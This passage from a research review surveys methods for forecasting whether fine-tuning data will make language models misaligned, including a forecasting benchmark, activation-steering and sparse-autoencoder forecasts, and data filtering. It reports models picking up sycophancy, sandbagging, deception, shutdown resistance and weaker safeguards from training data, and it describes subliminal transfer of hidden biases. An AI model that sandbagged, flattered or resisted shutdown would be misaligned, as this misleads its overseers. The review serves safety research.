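This is compatible with the probit line, which describes the part of the out-of-domain rate that follows from the in-domain rate. Boglioni and colleagues studied the rest. If the line fits very well, the remaining errors are small and may be mostly noise, which would also make their correlations inconsistent. The evidence from Boglioni and colleagues covers only accuracy on one kind of task, and most models stayed close to chance on several of the tests. Still, it suggests that we should not expect a model that falls below the line for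 cooking to fall below it for cybersecurity too.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility toward humans. Models that gave misaligned answers to the eight original misalignment questions at nearly the same rate could differ greatly in which of these behaviors had increased. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

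Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that general misalignment and untruthfulness often did not worsen together. Training on insecure code made at least one of them significantly worse in 15 cases, but both in only 5 of those. A developer concerned about deception would therefore need to fit the line to earlier tests of deception, because a line fitted to unsafe advice could predict unsafe advice accurately and still fail to predict deception.

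## Forecasting by reading the training data

A developer can read the demonstrations before training anything, whereas fitting a line requires earlier fine-tuning runs. If the demonstrations are dangerous medical answers, reading a few would probably be enough to expect some spread to other behavior. But such forecasts can be unreliable, because few of the experts asked beforehand foresaw the effects of fine-tuning on insecure code.

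The largest test of such forecasts is AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Alignment Forecasting*. For each of its more than 5,000 questions, the forecaster gives the probability that a particular failure mode will "emerge" after a particular model is fine-tuned on a particular dataset. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

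### When a failure counts as emerged

Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions with four responses, one of which is misaligned. In one sycophancy question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned response praises the plan. The model answers each question 20 times, and its failure rate is the share of answers that pick the misaligned response. This rate is typically about 3% before fine-tuning.

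A failure mode has emerged if the rise in this rate passes two tests:

- **Significance.** A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the tuned and untuned models question by question. It ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.05).
- **Minimum size.** With 200 paired questions, even a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. The average rise must therefore also exceed μ + *K*σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that six harmless datasets cause in the same model. Chen and colleagues set *K* for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless results would pass.

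Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy rate by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and *K* is 2. The threshold is then 1 point, so a rise from 3% to 5% counts but one from 3% to 3.8% does not.

The threshold can be very low for a model that harmless training barely changes, so "emerged" can describe a change that few users would notice. In 15% of the emerged cases from datasets other than the harmless ones, the rise was less than one percentage point. Stricter definitions of "emerged" gave similar forecasting results, so the findings don't depend on these cases.

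### Stronger models and unseen datasets

The test imitates the situation of a developer who has experience with weaker models and wants a forecast for a stronger one. Chen and colleagues ranked the models by a published index of general capability, used the 12 weakest for training and kept the top five, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for testing. They also separated the datasets, so both the model and the dataset in each of the 426 test questions are new to the forecaster.

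Ten of the 32 datasets each demonstrate one failure in one subject, such as invented statistics in medical answers. The researchers kept only responses that a GPT-5 monitor would not flag as unsafe. Six datasets contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of post-training data, and examples of a failure make up 0% to 50% of each dataset.

The test is narrower than these totals suggest. Six of its nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, a general collection of conversations, and three of those six have sycophantic examples mixed in. The other three datasets contain sycophantic business advice, sandbagging on coding tasks and harmless health questions. The forecaster predicts all 16 failure modes, but the researchers planted only two of them in the test data. All 16 also occur in the training questions, so the test can't show how well the method would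 forecast a failure nobody had measured before.

### The decomposed forecaster

Chen and colleagues' own method breaks the forecast into four signals, all of them available before the target model is fine-tuned:

- The **base rate** α is how often the failure mode emerged across the training runs.
- The **coherence score** γ rates how consistently and deliberately the dataset pushes a model toward that failure mode.
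- The **breadth score** *B* is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode.
- The **untuned rate** *b* is how often the target model already picks the misaligned response.

Two language models produce the coherence scores. An auditor, GPT-5, searches the dataset and usually reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples. It then writes a report of at most 200 words on any harmful patterns and how common they are, without knowing which model or failure mode the forecast concerns. For the sycophantic business advice, it estimated that nearly every response endorsed the user's premise and that 60–70% gave hedged approval to risky or ethically dubious tactics.

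Gemini 2.5 Pro receives this report, some of the raw examples, and a definition of one failure mode. It scores coherence from 0 to 100, giving high scores to bad behavior that looks competent and intentional and low scores to scattered mistakes. The forecaster averages the scores from five readings.

A logistic regression, fitted to the outcomes of earlier fine-tuning runs, combines the signals:

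*s* = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40*B* − 0.19*b*, and probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

Each signal enters the formula as the number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training questions. The table shows an invented example, the risk of sycophancy when a developer fine-tunes one model on either of two datasets.

| | Flattering business advice | Astronomy questions |
|---|---|---|
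| Constant | −1.97 | −1.97 |
| Base rate of sycophancy (α = 0.5 for both) | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Coherence (γ = 1.0 and −1.0) | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Breadth (*B* = 1.2 and −1.1) | +2.88 | −2.64 |
| Untuned rate (*b* = −1.0 for both) | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Total *s* | 1.08 | −3.44 |
| Probability | 75% | 3% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the breadth score. The base rate matters too. For a failure mode that rarely emerges, with α at −1.0 and the other signals unchanged, the forecast for the business advice would fall from 75% to 41%.

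The negative weight on coherence is a statistical side effect, not evidence that a more coherent push toward sycophancy makes sycophancy less likely. The breadth score is itself one of the coherence scores, so the two have a correlation of 0.97, and the regression uses one to correct the other. Removing coherence from the formula left the accuracy of the forecasts essentially unchanged.

### Results

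The Brier score, unlike AUROC, depends on how accurate the probabilities themselves are. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Always answering 25%, about the rate at which failures emerged in the training questions, would score about 0.17 on this test.

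| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model, trained on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling without this training | 0.553 | 0.190 |

Frontier models did much worse when asked directly. Their prompt contained 100 training examples, the definition of the failure mode, the untuned model's failure rates and a description of the emergence rule. The 17 models tested had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Showing them more training examples did not help.

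Chen and colleagues also asked each target model to forecast its own change, since a model might have information about itself that other forecasters lack. These forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than chance. The target models were weaker than the frontier forecasters, so they may be poor at forecasting in general.

Three frontier models forecast better when they could also see how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. Their AUROCs rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results. However, a developer would have to do an extra training run to get those results, and the decomposed forecaster did better without one.

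When given the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 25% forecast. It could identify the riskier cases but could not estimate how often such cases end in failure, which the regression had learned from 2,336 past outcomes. The prompted models were also at a disadvantage because they were not given the numerical threshold for each target model, while the regression was trained on labels that reflected such thresholds.

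Training on past outcomes also helped in a similar task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 predicted which research ideas would work better. Training on the outcomes of earlier ideas raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%, while training on its own written reasoning about those ideas resulted in about 48%.

Inkling did not benefit from its own reasoning either, with an AUROC of 0.542, but that comparison is less reliable. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to a reasonably good forecast, and Inkling tended to underestimate the risk. This left usable reasoning for 87% of the cases in which no failure emerged but only 34% of those in which one did, so failures were underrepresented in the training data.

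The decomposed forecaster's result does not depend on this one division of the data, but its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across 200 random divisions into training and test sets. So its performance on a developer's next few datasets could be noticeably better or worse than 0.80.

### What reading the data adds

The base rate of each failure mode ranks cases better than any frontier model asked directly, even though it includes no information about the dataset. This is possible because some failure modes emerge far more often than others. But a developer choosing between datasets usually wants to know something else, such as which of them will make the model deceptive. The base rate of deception is the same for every dataset, so it can't help with that choice. When Chen and colleagues computed AUROC separately within each failure mode, the base rate scored exactly 0.5 and the full forecaster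 scored 0.79.

Within each dataset, the task is mostly to tell which failures that dataset will cause. On the same measure, a version of the forecaster that used only the base rate and the untuned rate scored 0.841, and adding the auditor's and reader's scores left this at 0.841. Reading the data therefore helped identify dangerous datasets, but it did not improve on the two rates in predicting which failures a given dataset would cause.

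The breadth score measures only a dataset's strongest push toward any single failure mode. Across datasets, it has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerge after fine-tuning. A dataset that pushes hard toward one failure therefore tends to cause many, as one would expect if demonstrations of flattery or sandbagging also strengthen a more general bad character.

The correlation is weaker evidence about breadth if breadth means how far failures spread relative to how well the model learns the demonstrated failure. A dataset with a high score may cause many failures because the model learns the demonstrated one thoroughly, as on the probit line. Some of the correlation probably reflects only the difference between harmful and clean datasets. The correlation also leaves about 38% of the variation in the number of failures unexplained.

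Three of the four signals are the same for every target model, and the fourth, the untuned rate, has only a small and uncertain effect. This is a serious gap because as much as 40% of the variation in outcomes depended on the pairing of model and dataset. That figure includes noise, so the true share is lower. But the OLMo checkpoints reacted in opposite ways to the same insecure code, so differences between models can be real, and they don't show up in the dataset's text. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) looks for them inside the untuned model, using its average activations on the training data, which outsiders can't obtain for a proprietary model.

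Someone reading the training data may not notice the properties that matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made models misaligned and then retrained them on good examples. Both the misalignment and the recovery were highly sensitive to superficial features of the datasets. The apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. An auditor looking for deception or flattery would have little reason to report that the responses were short.

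### Datasets selected to be surprising

Ye and colleagues provide a harder test because they selected their datasets partly for side effects that language models had failed to predict. One dataset consists of ordinary questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

They gave machine learning researchers a selection of 64 datasets and asked which of eight behaviors each would produce. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 participants. Many datasets produced more than one of the behaviors, and any of these counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The participants scored 63%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%.

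GPT-5.6 Sol's score overstates how well it predicted the behavior each dataset was designed to produce. "Resisting shutdown" was a correct answer for 67% of the datasets, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human experts. The model often chose it when it missed the intended behavior. Counting only the intended behavior, the model was right 57% of the time and the experts 21%, while random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

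This is still far above chance, whereas frontier models asked directly did poorly on AlignmentForecastBench. But Ye and colleagues told the forecasters that every dataset produced one of the listed behaviors, so they only had to match each dataset to its behavior. A forecaster on AlignmentForecastBench has to judge whether the effect will be large enough to count, and a developer screening new data doesn't know whether there is any effect.

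In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and listed up to four side effects without seeing any options. For 19% of the datasets in the full collection, none of its guesses matched the intended behavior. Some of these guesses may have described other behaviors that the dataset also produced. But in some cases, a developer who tested only for the predicted side effects would have missed a real one.

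Neither study covers very small datasets. Every dataset in AlignmentForecastBench has 1,000 examples, and those of Ye and colleagues have about 150. An auditor could easily read all ten demonstrations in a smaller dataset, but the regression's weights reflect the results of training on 1,000. The regression would probably overestimate the risk from ten equally bad examples, since a model may barely learn the behavior from so few, but nobody has measured the size of this error.

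### Multiple-choice labels and filtering

The forecasts are only as meaningful as the labels they predict. A model may pick a sycophantic response from a list but not write one, or the reverse. Different measurements of the same model can disagree, as they did for the insecure-code models that almost never described themselves as misaligned.

Misalignment rates on multiple-choice questions can also rise because a model has become less competent. Domingues and colleagues warn that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability after fine-tuning. For example, a fine-tuned model might answer 5% of questions at random and otherwise behave as before. A random choice among four options is misaligned 25% of the time, so a failure rate of 3% would rise by about 1.1 points. The comparison with harmless fine-tuning controls for this only if the harmless datasets reduce the model's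 ability as much as the harmful ones do.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their forecasts were useful in practice by using them to filter training data. They forecast the risk of each failure mode, then gave a language model the forecast and its reasoning and had it remove examples that showed the risky behaviors. They repeated this until no forecast exceeded the level expected for harmless data.

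The forecasts made the filter more accurate on a mixture of harmless, sycophantic and sandbagging examples. Without them, it caught 2% of the sandbagging examples, or 9% with a more neutrally worded prompt. With them, it caught 21%, still leaving most of the sandbagging in the data.

They then filtered 1,000 UltraChat conversations, which had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning data, and removed 244 of them. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the multiple-choice failure rate, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes, with decreases counted as zero.

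| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | 244 conversations removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering lowered the failure rate in all three models, but for GPT-4.1, removing conversations at random worked better. Most of the reductions were tiny, perhaps because ordinary UltraChat contains little to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the misalignment this added by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

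GPT-5.5 also audited versions of GPT-4.1 using Petri, a tool from Anthropic. It held open-ended conversations of up to 30 turns with each version, trying to bring out bad behavior, and then rated how concerning the behavior was from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations per version, the average rating was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data, and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between filtered and unfiltered data could easily be chance, and filtering showed no advantage in conversations of up to 10 turns.

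This doesn't show that the forecasts fail to predict open-ended behavior. Training on the unfiltered data had barely changed GPT-4.1, so even a perfect filter could have made little difference. A forecast about a whole dataset may also be a poor guide to which examples to remove. A direct test would compare forecasts with open-ended behavior after training on the clearly harmful datasets.

### Predicting task scores

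Forecasts of ordinary performance are much more precise. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, after fine-tuning on different datasets with different settings. They described each planned run by 24 numbers and trained a set of decision trees on earlier runs. The study used more than 1,300 runs in total. On 370 new runs, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions were within 3 points of the true score.

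Ten of the 24 numbers come from a trial run of 100 training steps, so the full method needs some fine-tuning before it can make a forecast. The other 14 describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates, the variety of its vocabulary and how predictable its text is to a reference model. They are automated measures related to the diversity and quality that the LIMA experiments varied. Using only these 14 numbers, the typical error was 3.50 points and 49.3% of predictions were within 3 points.

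Even this version had an R² of 0.96, partly because the runs differed so much. Fewer than half of the test runs scored above 50% on MMLU. One run scored 20.2%, which is below chance on questions with four options. Its data was full of duplicates and outliers, and its loss was unstable in the trial run. After the researchers cleaned the data and changed the training settings, including the learning rate, the score rose to 48.7%. Much of the method's success therefore comes from recognizing runs that would badly damage the model.

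Those warning signs do little to predict unintended behavior. A set of fluent, varied and dangerous medical answers could contain few duplicates and produce a smoothly falling loss, and the model's advice would become more harmful as it learned the answers better. Luo and colleagues say that TuneAhead is not a safety filter.

A benchmark score is also easier to specify as a target than a side effect. Every run has an MMLU score, and a developer can name the test in advance. To predict a side effect, someone must first think of the behavior and then find prompts that bring it out. Past runs also provide less information about side effects, because each emergence label is only a yes or no.

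Language models know something about how training works, so ignorance of it can't fully explain their poor forecasts of misalignment. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the settings and the first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest of each curve. The best models slightly outperformed the best curve-fitting method on smooth loss curves and clearly outperformed it on noisy rewards from reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, a change in the training code took effect only after the part of the curve the models had seen. Two models used a description of that change to rank all 36 pairs correctly.

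But no method in that study could reliably predict which runs would eventually fail. The models had also seen the start of each curve and were predicting how it would continue. In alignment forecasting, the only comparable measurement before training is the untuned model's failure rate. On its own, this rate had an AUROC of 0.410, so models that already picked more misaligned responses were, if anything, slightly less likely to be labeled as having developed the failure.

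## Forecasting from the model's internal activations

A forecaster with access to the untuned model's weights can run the demonstrations through the model and look at its activations. Unlike only reading the demonstrations, this accounts for differences between models and may reveal properties of the data that no reader would notice.

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of such hidden properties. Researchers tell one model that it loves pandas, have it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tune a second model on the results. In one training example, the first model continues the list 195, 323, 338 with 343, 358, 373, which has no visible connection to pandas. After fine-tuning, the second model names the panda as its favorite animal more often.

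### Adding the dataset's average activation

*From Data to Behavior* introduces Data2Behavior, the task of predicting such effects before fine-tuning. The researchers used data from models that had been told to love pandas, New York City, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. Human annotators and language models had removed examples that seemed related to the target. GPT-4o found no bias in the remaining data, even when a prompt explained subliminal learning and listed the kinds of signals to look for.

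Their own method has three steps:

1. Run the untuned model on each of the *n* training examples and record the activations **h**<sub>i</sub> at the example's last token. Average them separately for each layer: **m** = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> **h**<sub>i</sub>.
2. Ask the untuned model test questions, such as what its favorite animal is. While it answers, replace the activations **a** in every layer with **a** + α**m**, where α sets the strength of the change.
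3. Sample ten answers to each question. The share that names the target is the forecast.

This is a form of steering, but the vector comes from the training data alone, without a contrasting set of texts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Bias in the data | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
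| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

All four forecasts were rises of 7 to 13 percentage points. They were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, but the rate for Reagan rose 89 points, about seven times the forecast, and the rate for New York fell 72 points. In a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the panda forecast was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.

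The method predicts size poorly, which is expected because it ignores the training recipe. The average activation doesn't depend on the number of training passes or the learning rate. It also doesn't measure the model's error on the demonstrations, which helps determine how much the weights change.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the bias lowered the model's preference for New York even further than the biased data had, to 0.8%. The biased data therefore probably favored New York slightly, while something the two datasets had in common pushed the model strongly the other way. A forecast of the difference between the two datasets' effects might have had the right sign, but it would still have badly misled a developer who wanted to know what the tuned model would answer.

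### Choosing how much to add

The forecast depends on α, and the best value differs between models and tasks. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and used "the best result" as their prediction. In the appendix, they describe increasing α until the behavior is as visible as possible while the model still writes coherently. A developer could follow that rule without training anything, whereas choosing the result closest to the fine-tuned model would use the outcome to make the forecast.

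Their safety results suggest they did follow it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on four datasets and measured how often it gave unsafe responses to 200 jailbreak prompts. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40.8%.

| Fine-tuning data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless instructions on safety topics | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| 100 harmless instructions on other topics | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| 6,000 examples of secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
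| 6,000 examples of insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The reported forecasts for both sets of instructions used α = 2. Setting α to 1 would have given 43.3% and 46.9%, which are closer to the actual rates. This suggests that α was not chosen to match the outcome.

The rule still assumes that the behavior will increase. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so the highest rate between 0 and 8 can't be below the starting rate, and the method could not have forecast the fall in New York's rate. Taking the highest of several noisy measurements also biases the forecast upward. To offset this, the researchers ignore changes below a threshold. But the threshold differs between models and tasks, so a developer would have to set it for each new case. A fairer test would fix α and the threshold on some datasets and then forecast the results of others.

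All four safety forecasts were right about the direction of change. This is weak evidence, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken safety. The method predicted that instructions on other topics would cause the largest rise, but secure code did. Secure code did more damage than insecure code, so weaker resistance to jailbreaks is clearly different from emergent misalignment, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method could forecast the latter.

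The researchers also tried subtracting the average instead of adding it. For Reagan, this had the opposite effect, as expected, lowering his rate from 9.4% to between 4.4% and 6.8%, depending on the number of examples in the average. For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. That forecast may therefore reflect a disturbance of the model's safety behavior more than a push from the data toward unsafe answers. But not every disturbance has this effect, since adding a random vector lowered the rate to 35.7%.

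Four examples were enough to find the direction of the Reagan shift. With α = 1, averaging over four examples raised Reagan's rate to 15.6%, and averaging over 256 raised it to 16.6%. Four were enough because every example in the dataset came from a model with the same bias. The researchers expect the task to be harder when biased and ordinary examples are mixed. The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning on four examples would change the model, since the actual rise to 98.4% came from fine-tuning on 8,747.

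The forecasts took about 7.5 minutes on one processor for Qwen3-14B, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for fine-tuning, which is short enough that a developer could train the model and test it instead. Forecasting saves more time for Gemma 3 12B, where it took 11 or 12 minutes and fine-tuning took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Features that separate preferred from rejected responses

A forecaster who only tests whether training changes what a model says about pandas won't find out whether it also changes what the model says about Reagan. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire avoid having to name the behavior first by listing the features that a dataset rewards and predicting which will grow.

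Their data consists of preferences instead of demonstrations. Each item has a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected response *y*<sup>−</sup>. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by minimizing the average of

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) ) ] ).

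Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, β is a scaling factor, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves the probability of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

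DPO can therefore teach a model anything that distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, whether or not anyone intended it. If the preferred responses contain more bold text, the model may learn to use more of it. In theory, the ideal result is the same kind of reweighting that Li and Liu describe. If the rewarded properties are independent, each contributes separately to the change in a response's log-probability, which is the reason for examining the features one group at a time.

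Bhalla and colleagues' dataset-wide method works as follows:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder on both responses in each pair and record which features are active on more than 1% of the tokens.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 groups.
3. Score each pair on each group of features. The score is the number of features active only in the preferred response, minus the number active only in the rejected one, divided by the size of the group. If a group has ten features related to refusing, and three are active only in the preferred response and one only in the rejected response, the score is 0.2.
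4. Sort the pairs into 512 sets by the content of their responses, ignoring which response was preferred. Compare the average score in each set with the average over all other pairs.

The last comparison removes tendencies common to the whole dataset. For example, if preferred responses are usually longer, many features will be active in them for that reason alone. The researchers also split the data in half and discard any result whose sign differs between the halves. Finally, a language model writes a description of each group, so a developer can see which behaviors the data may teach.

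A second method first groups prompts that activate similar features, such as questions about physics, then measures how preferred and rejected responses differ within each group. This can reveal a behavior that the data rewards only in certain situations.

### Checking the predicted features

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, an open preference dataset from the developers of OLMo 3. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each group of features had changed. R² between predicted and actual changes was 0.9 for the dataset-wide method and 0.58 for the method tied to particular prompts. The researchers expected the second figure to be lower because many of the prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data (roughly 260 pairs), so other pairs can easily outweigh their effect.

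Even an R² of 0.9 is weak evidence about how far a few examples generalize. Dolci has almost 260,000 preference pairs, more than a hundred times the 2,048 demonstrations in Mukherjee and colleagues' standard run. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the method mainly predicted what the model would learn in domain. Features that are more common in preferred responses should become more common after training on them. The result is most relevant to the probit line, which requires an in-domain rate from another source. Feature counts might help predict that rate, but someone would first have to convert them into the share of responses that show a behavior.

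The safety features provided a better test of breadth. The method showed that the preferred responses in Dolci often comply with unsafe requests, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. After DPO, the model did worse on outside tests such as HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The researchers found the same change in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The forecast correctly predicted the direction of a change that nobody had set out to teach, on prompts from outside the dataset, but it didn't estimate how much the safeguards would weaken.

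The prompt-based method suggested four more specific behaviors:

- flattering responses to speculative questions about physics;
- fan fiction with questionable content;
- recognizing which benchmark a test question came from;
- adding links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

All four became more common after DPO. But Bhalla and colleagues picked these examples because they were striking, so the result doesn't show how often such predictions are right.

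Another of their experiments shows why the size of a change is hard to predict from the training data. They rewrote about 5% of the supervised fine-tuning responses to mention goblins, and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which the preferred response was about goblins. After training on this data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on a collection of general benchmarks, far more than a forecaster would have expected from counting the examples.

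Features also tend to change together. When the researchers altered DPO to discourage one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model often used fewer emojis, tables and dashes as well. Many of the detectors for a single habit apparently responded to decorative formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but reduced the intended habit less. A forecast that treats each feature separately could therefore miss side effects on related behaviors.

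### The response the model would have given anyway

Comparing preferred with rejected responses leaves out what the model would have written before training. This can reverse the sign of a forecast, as it did in experiments predicting how training would reorder 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations for each value and measured how far the average difference between preferred and rejected responses pointed along it. One dataset was meant to make models harmless, and its preferred responses were safer than its rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. Training made the model less safe, because even the preferred responses were more harmful than those the model gave before training.

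Most of the other forecasts had some success in predicting which values would rise or fall relative to the rest. For preference data and a narrow dataset of buggy code, activations worked better than text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. Embeddings did better on the other supervised fine-tuning data. In both cases, 1% of a dataset gave almost the same forecast as all of it.

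These successes may simply reflect the model's general tendency to refuse, since many of the values rise and fall with it. The researchers also warn against reading the forecast for one value alone, because many unrelated datasets might point in that value's direction. The same problem may affect the method in *From Data to Behavior*. The average activation over a dataset includes whatever is common to nearly all text, and adding it could affect a behavior for reasons unrelated to that dataset.

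### Accuracy in subjects outside the training data

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's accuracy in others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast the size of this effect with a transferability score based on sparse autoencoder features. Their main training set was LIMO's 817 math problems with long solutions.

They first estimate which features fine-tuning will change. To do this without training, they put two solved LIMO problems in the prompt before a new problem. Let *h*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) be the activity of feature *j* on problem *x* alone, and *h*<sub>j</sub>(*c*,*x*) its activity when the solved problems *c* come first. They select the set *D* of 100 features with the largest average value of

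(*h*<sub>j</sub>(*c*,*x*) − *h*<sub>j</sub>(*x*))².

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of these were also among the 100 features that changed most after actual fine-tuning. The procedure worked less well without the sparse autoencoder, because fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly over the raw activations.

The next step is to measure how active the selected features are on questions *z* from another subject:

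score = average over *z* of Σ<sub>j∈D</sub> *h*<sub>j</sub>(*z*).

Suppose only two features were selected, with activities of 3 and 2 on engineering questions and 0 and 1 on law questions. Engineering would score 5 and law 1, so the forecast would be a larger change in engineering. A second version of the score uses the squared change in each selected feature when five solved questions from the new subject come first.

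The researchers fine-tuned three models on LIMO and compared the scores with the actual changes in accuracy on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The table shows the correlations.

| Version of the score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the selected features | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Change when solved examples come first | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

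For Qwen, the second version also had correlations of 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on conversations about mental health. The general similarity between the activations on LIMO and on each subject correlated at only 0.11 with the change in accuracy, probably because it counts many features that fine-tuning hardly affects.

However, Zhang and colleagues chose their test subjects after seeing the outcomes, keeping only those whose accuracy had changed the most and the least. Correlations are usually higher on such a selection than on all subjects, because it is easier to tell a large change from almost none than to rank several moderate ones. The comparison with general similarity is less affected if both measures were tested on the same subjects. The reported margins of error, mostly 0.01 to 0.03, come from repeating the experiment and don't account for the choice of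 subjects.

The score predicts how large a change will be, but not whether it will be a gain or a loss. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.8 points in engineering and 5.2 in physics, but by only 0.2 in law. On a separate math test, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 81.3%. Nearly all the changes on MMLU-Pro were losses, so in this experiment a larger predicted change almost always meant a larger loss. But in the original LIMO study, the same examples substantially raised a larger model's score on graduate-level science questions.

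The score is also in arbitrary units, so a developer would need results from earlier runs to know whether a score of 5 means a change of one percentage point or ten. Without those results, the developer can still rank subjects by risk and decide which need extra data. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding 220 engineering and law examples to LIMO, in proportion to the two subjects' scores. The tuned model then did about equally well in both subjects and kept most of its gain in math.

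The method worked much less well for reinforcement learning. The features that changed when solved problems came first overlapped less with the features that changed in training. The correlation was high again when the researchers used the features that had actually changed in training, but finding those features requires the trained model.

This score comes closest, among the activation-based methods, to forecasting breadth from a small dataset, because it uses only 817 examples and tests subjects they don't cover. But a drop in engineering accuracy is different from the spread of a trained behavior to that subject, and some of the drop could be general damage from ten training passes through long math solutions.

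### Which questions will change

Some questions on a topic the model wasn't fine-tuned on are much more likely than others to get misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests whether the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predict how harmless its answers will be afterward. The researchers took the activations **a** for each question and calculated (**a** · **d**)² for each of 150 random directions **d**. They then predicted the tuned model's harmlessness score from these 150 numbers, using a form of linear regression that ignores uninformative inputs.

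On questions left out of the fit, R² was between 0.2 and 0.5. Activations from the base model predicted as well as those from the fine-tuned assistant. This suggests that some questions are vulnerable because of how the model represented them before assistant training.

Although the regression's inputs are available before fine-tuning, the researchers fitted its weights to the scores of fine-tuned models, so the result explains those scores only after the fact. It could forecast scores if weights fitted to one dataset also worked for another. Such weights can transfer only partly, because different datasets make the model go wrong on different questions, while its activations on a question before fine-tuning are the same whichever dataset is used next.

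### Choosing data to produce a wanted generalization

A developer may also want to work backward, from the generalization they want to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe this as the inverse of interpretability. They measure how some quantities inside the model, μ, respond to small changes *h* in the weight given to each kind of training example. If χ is the table of these responses, then for small changes

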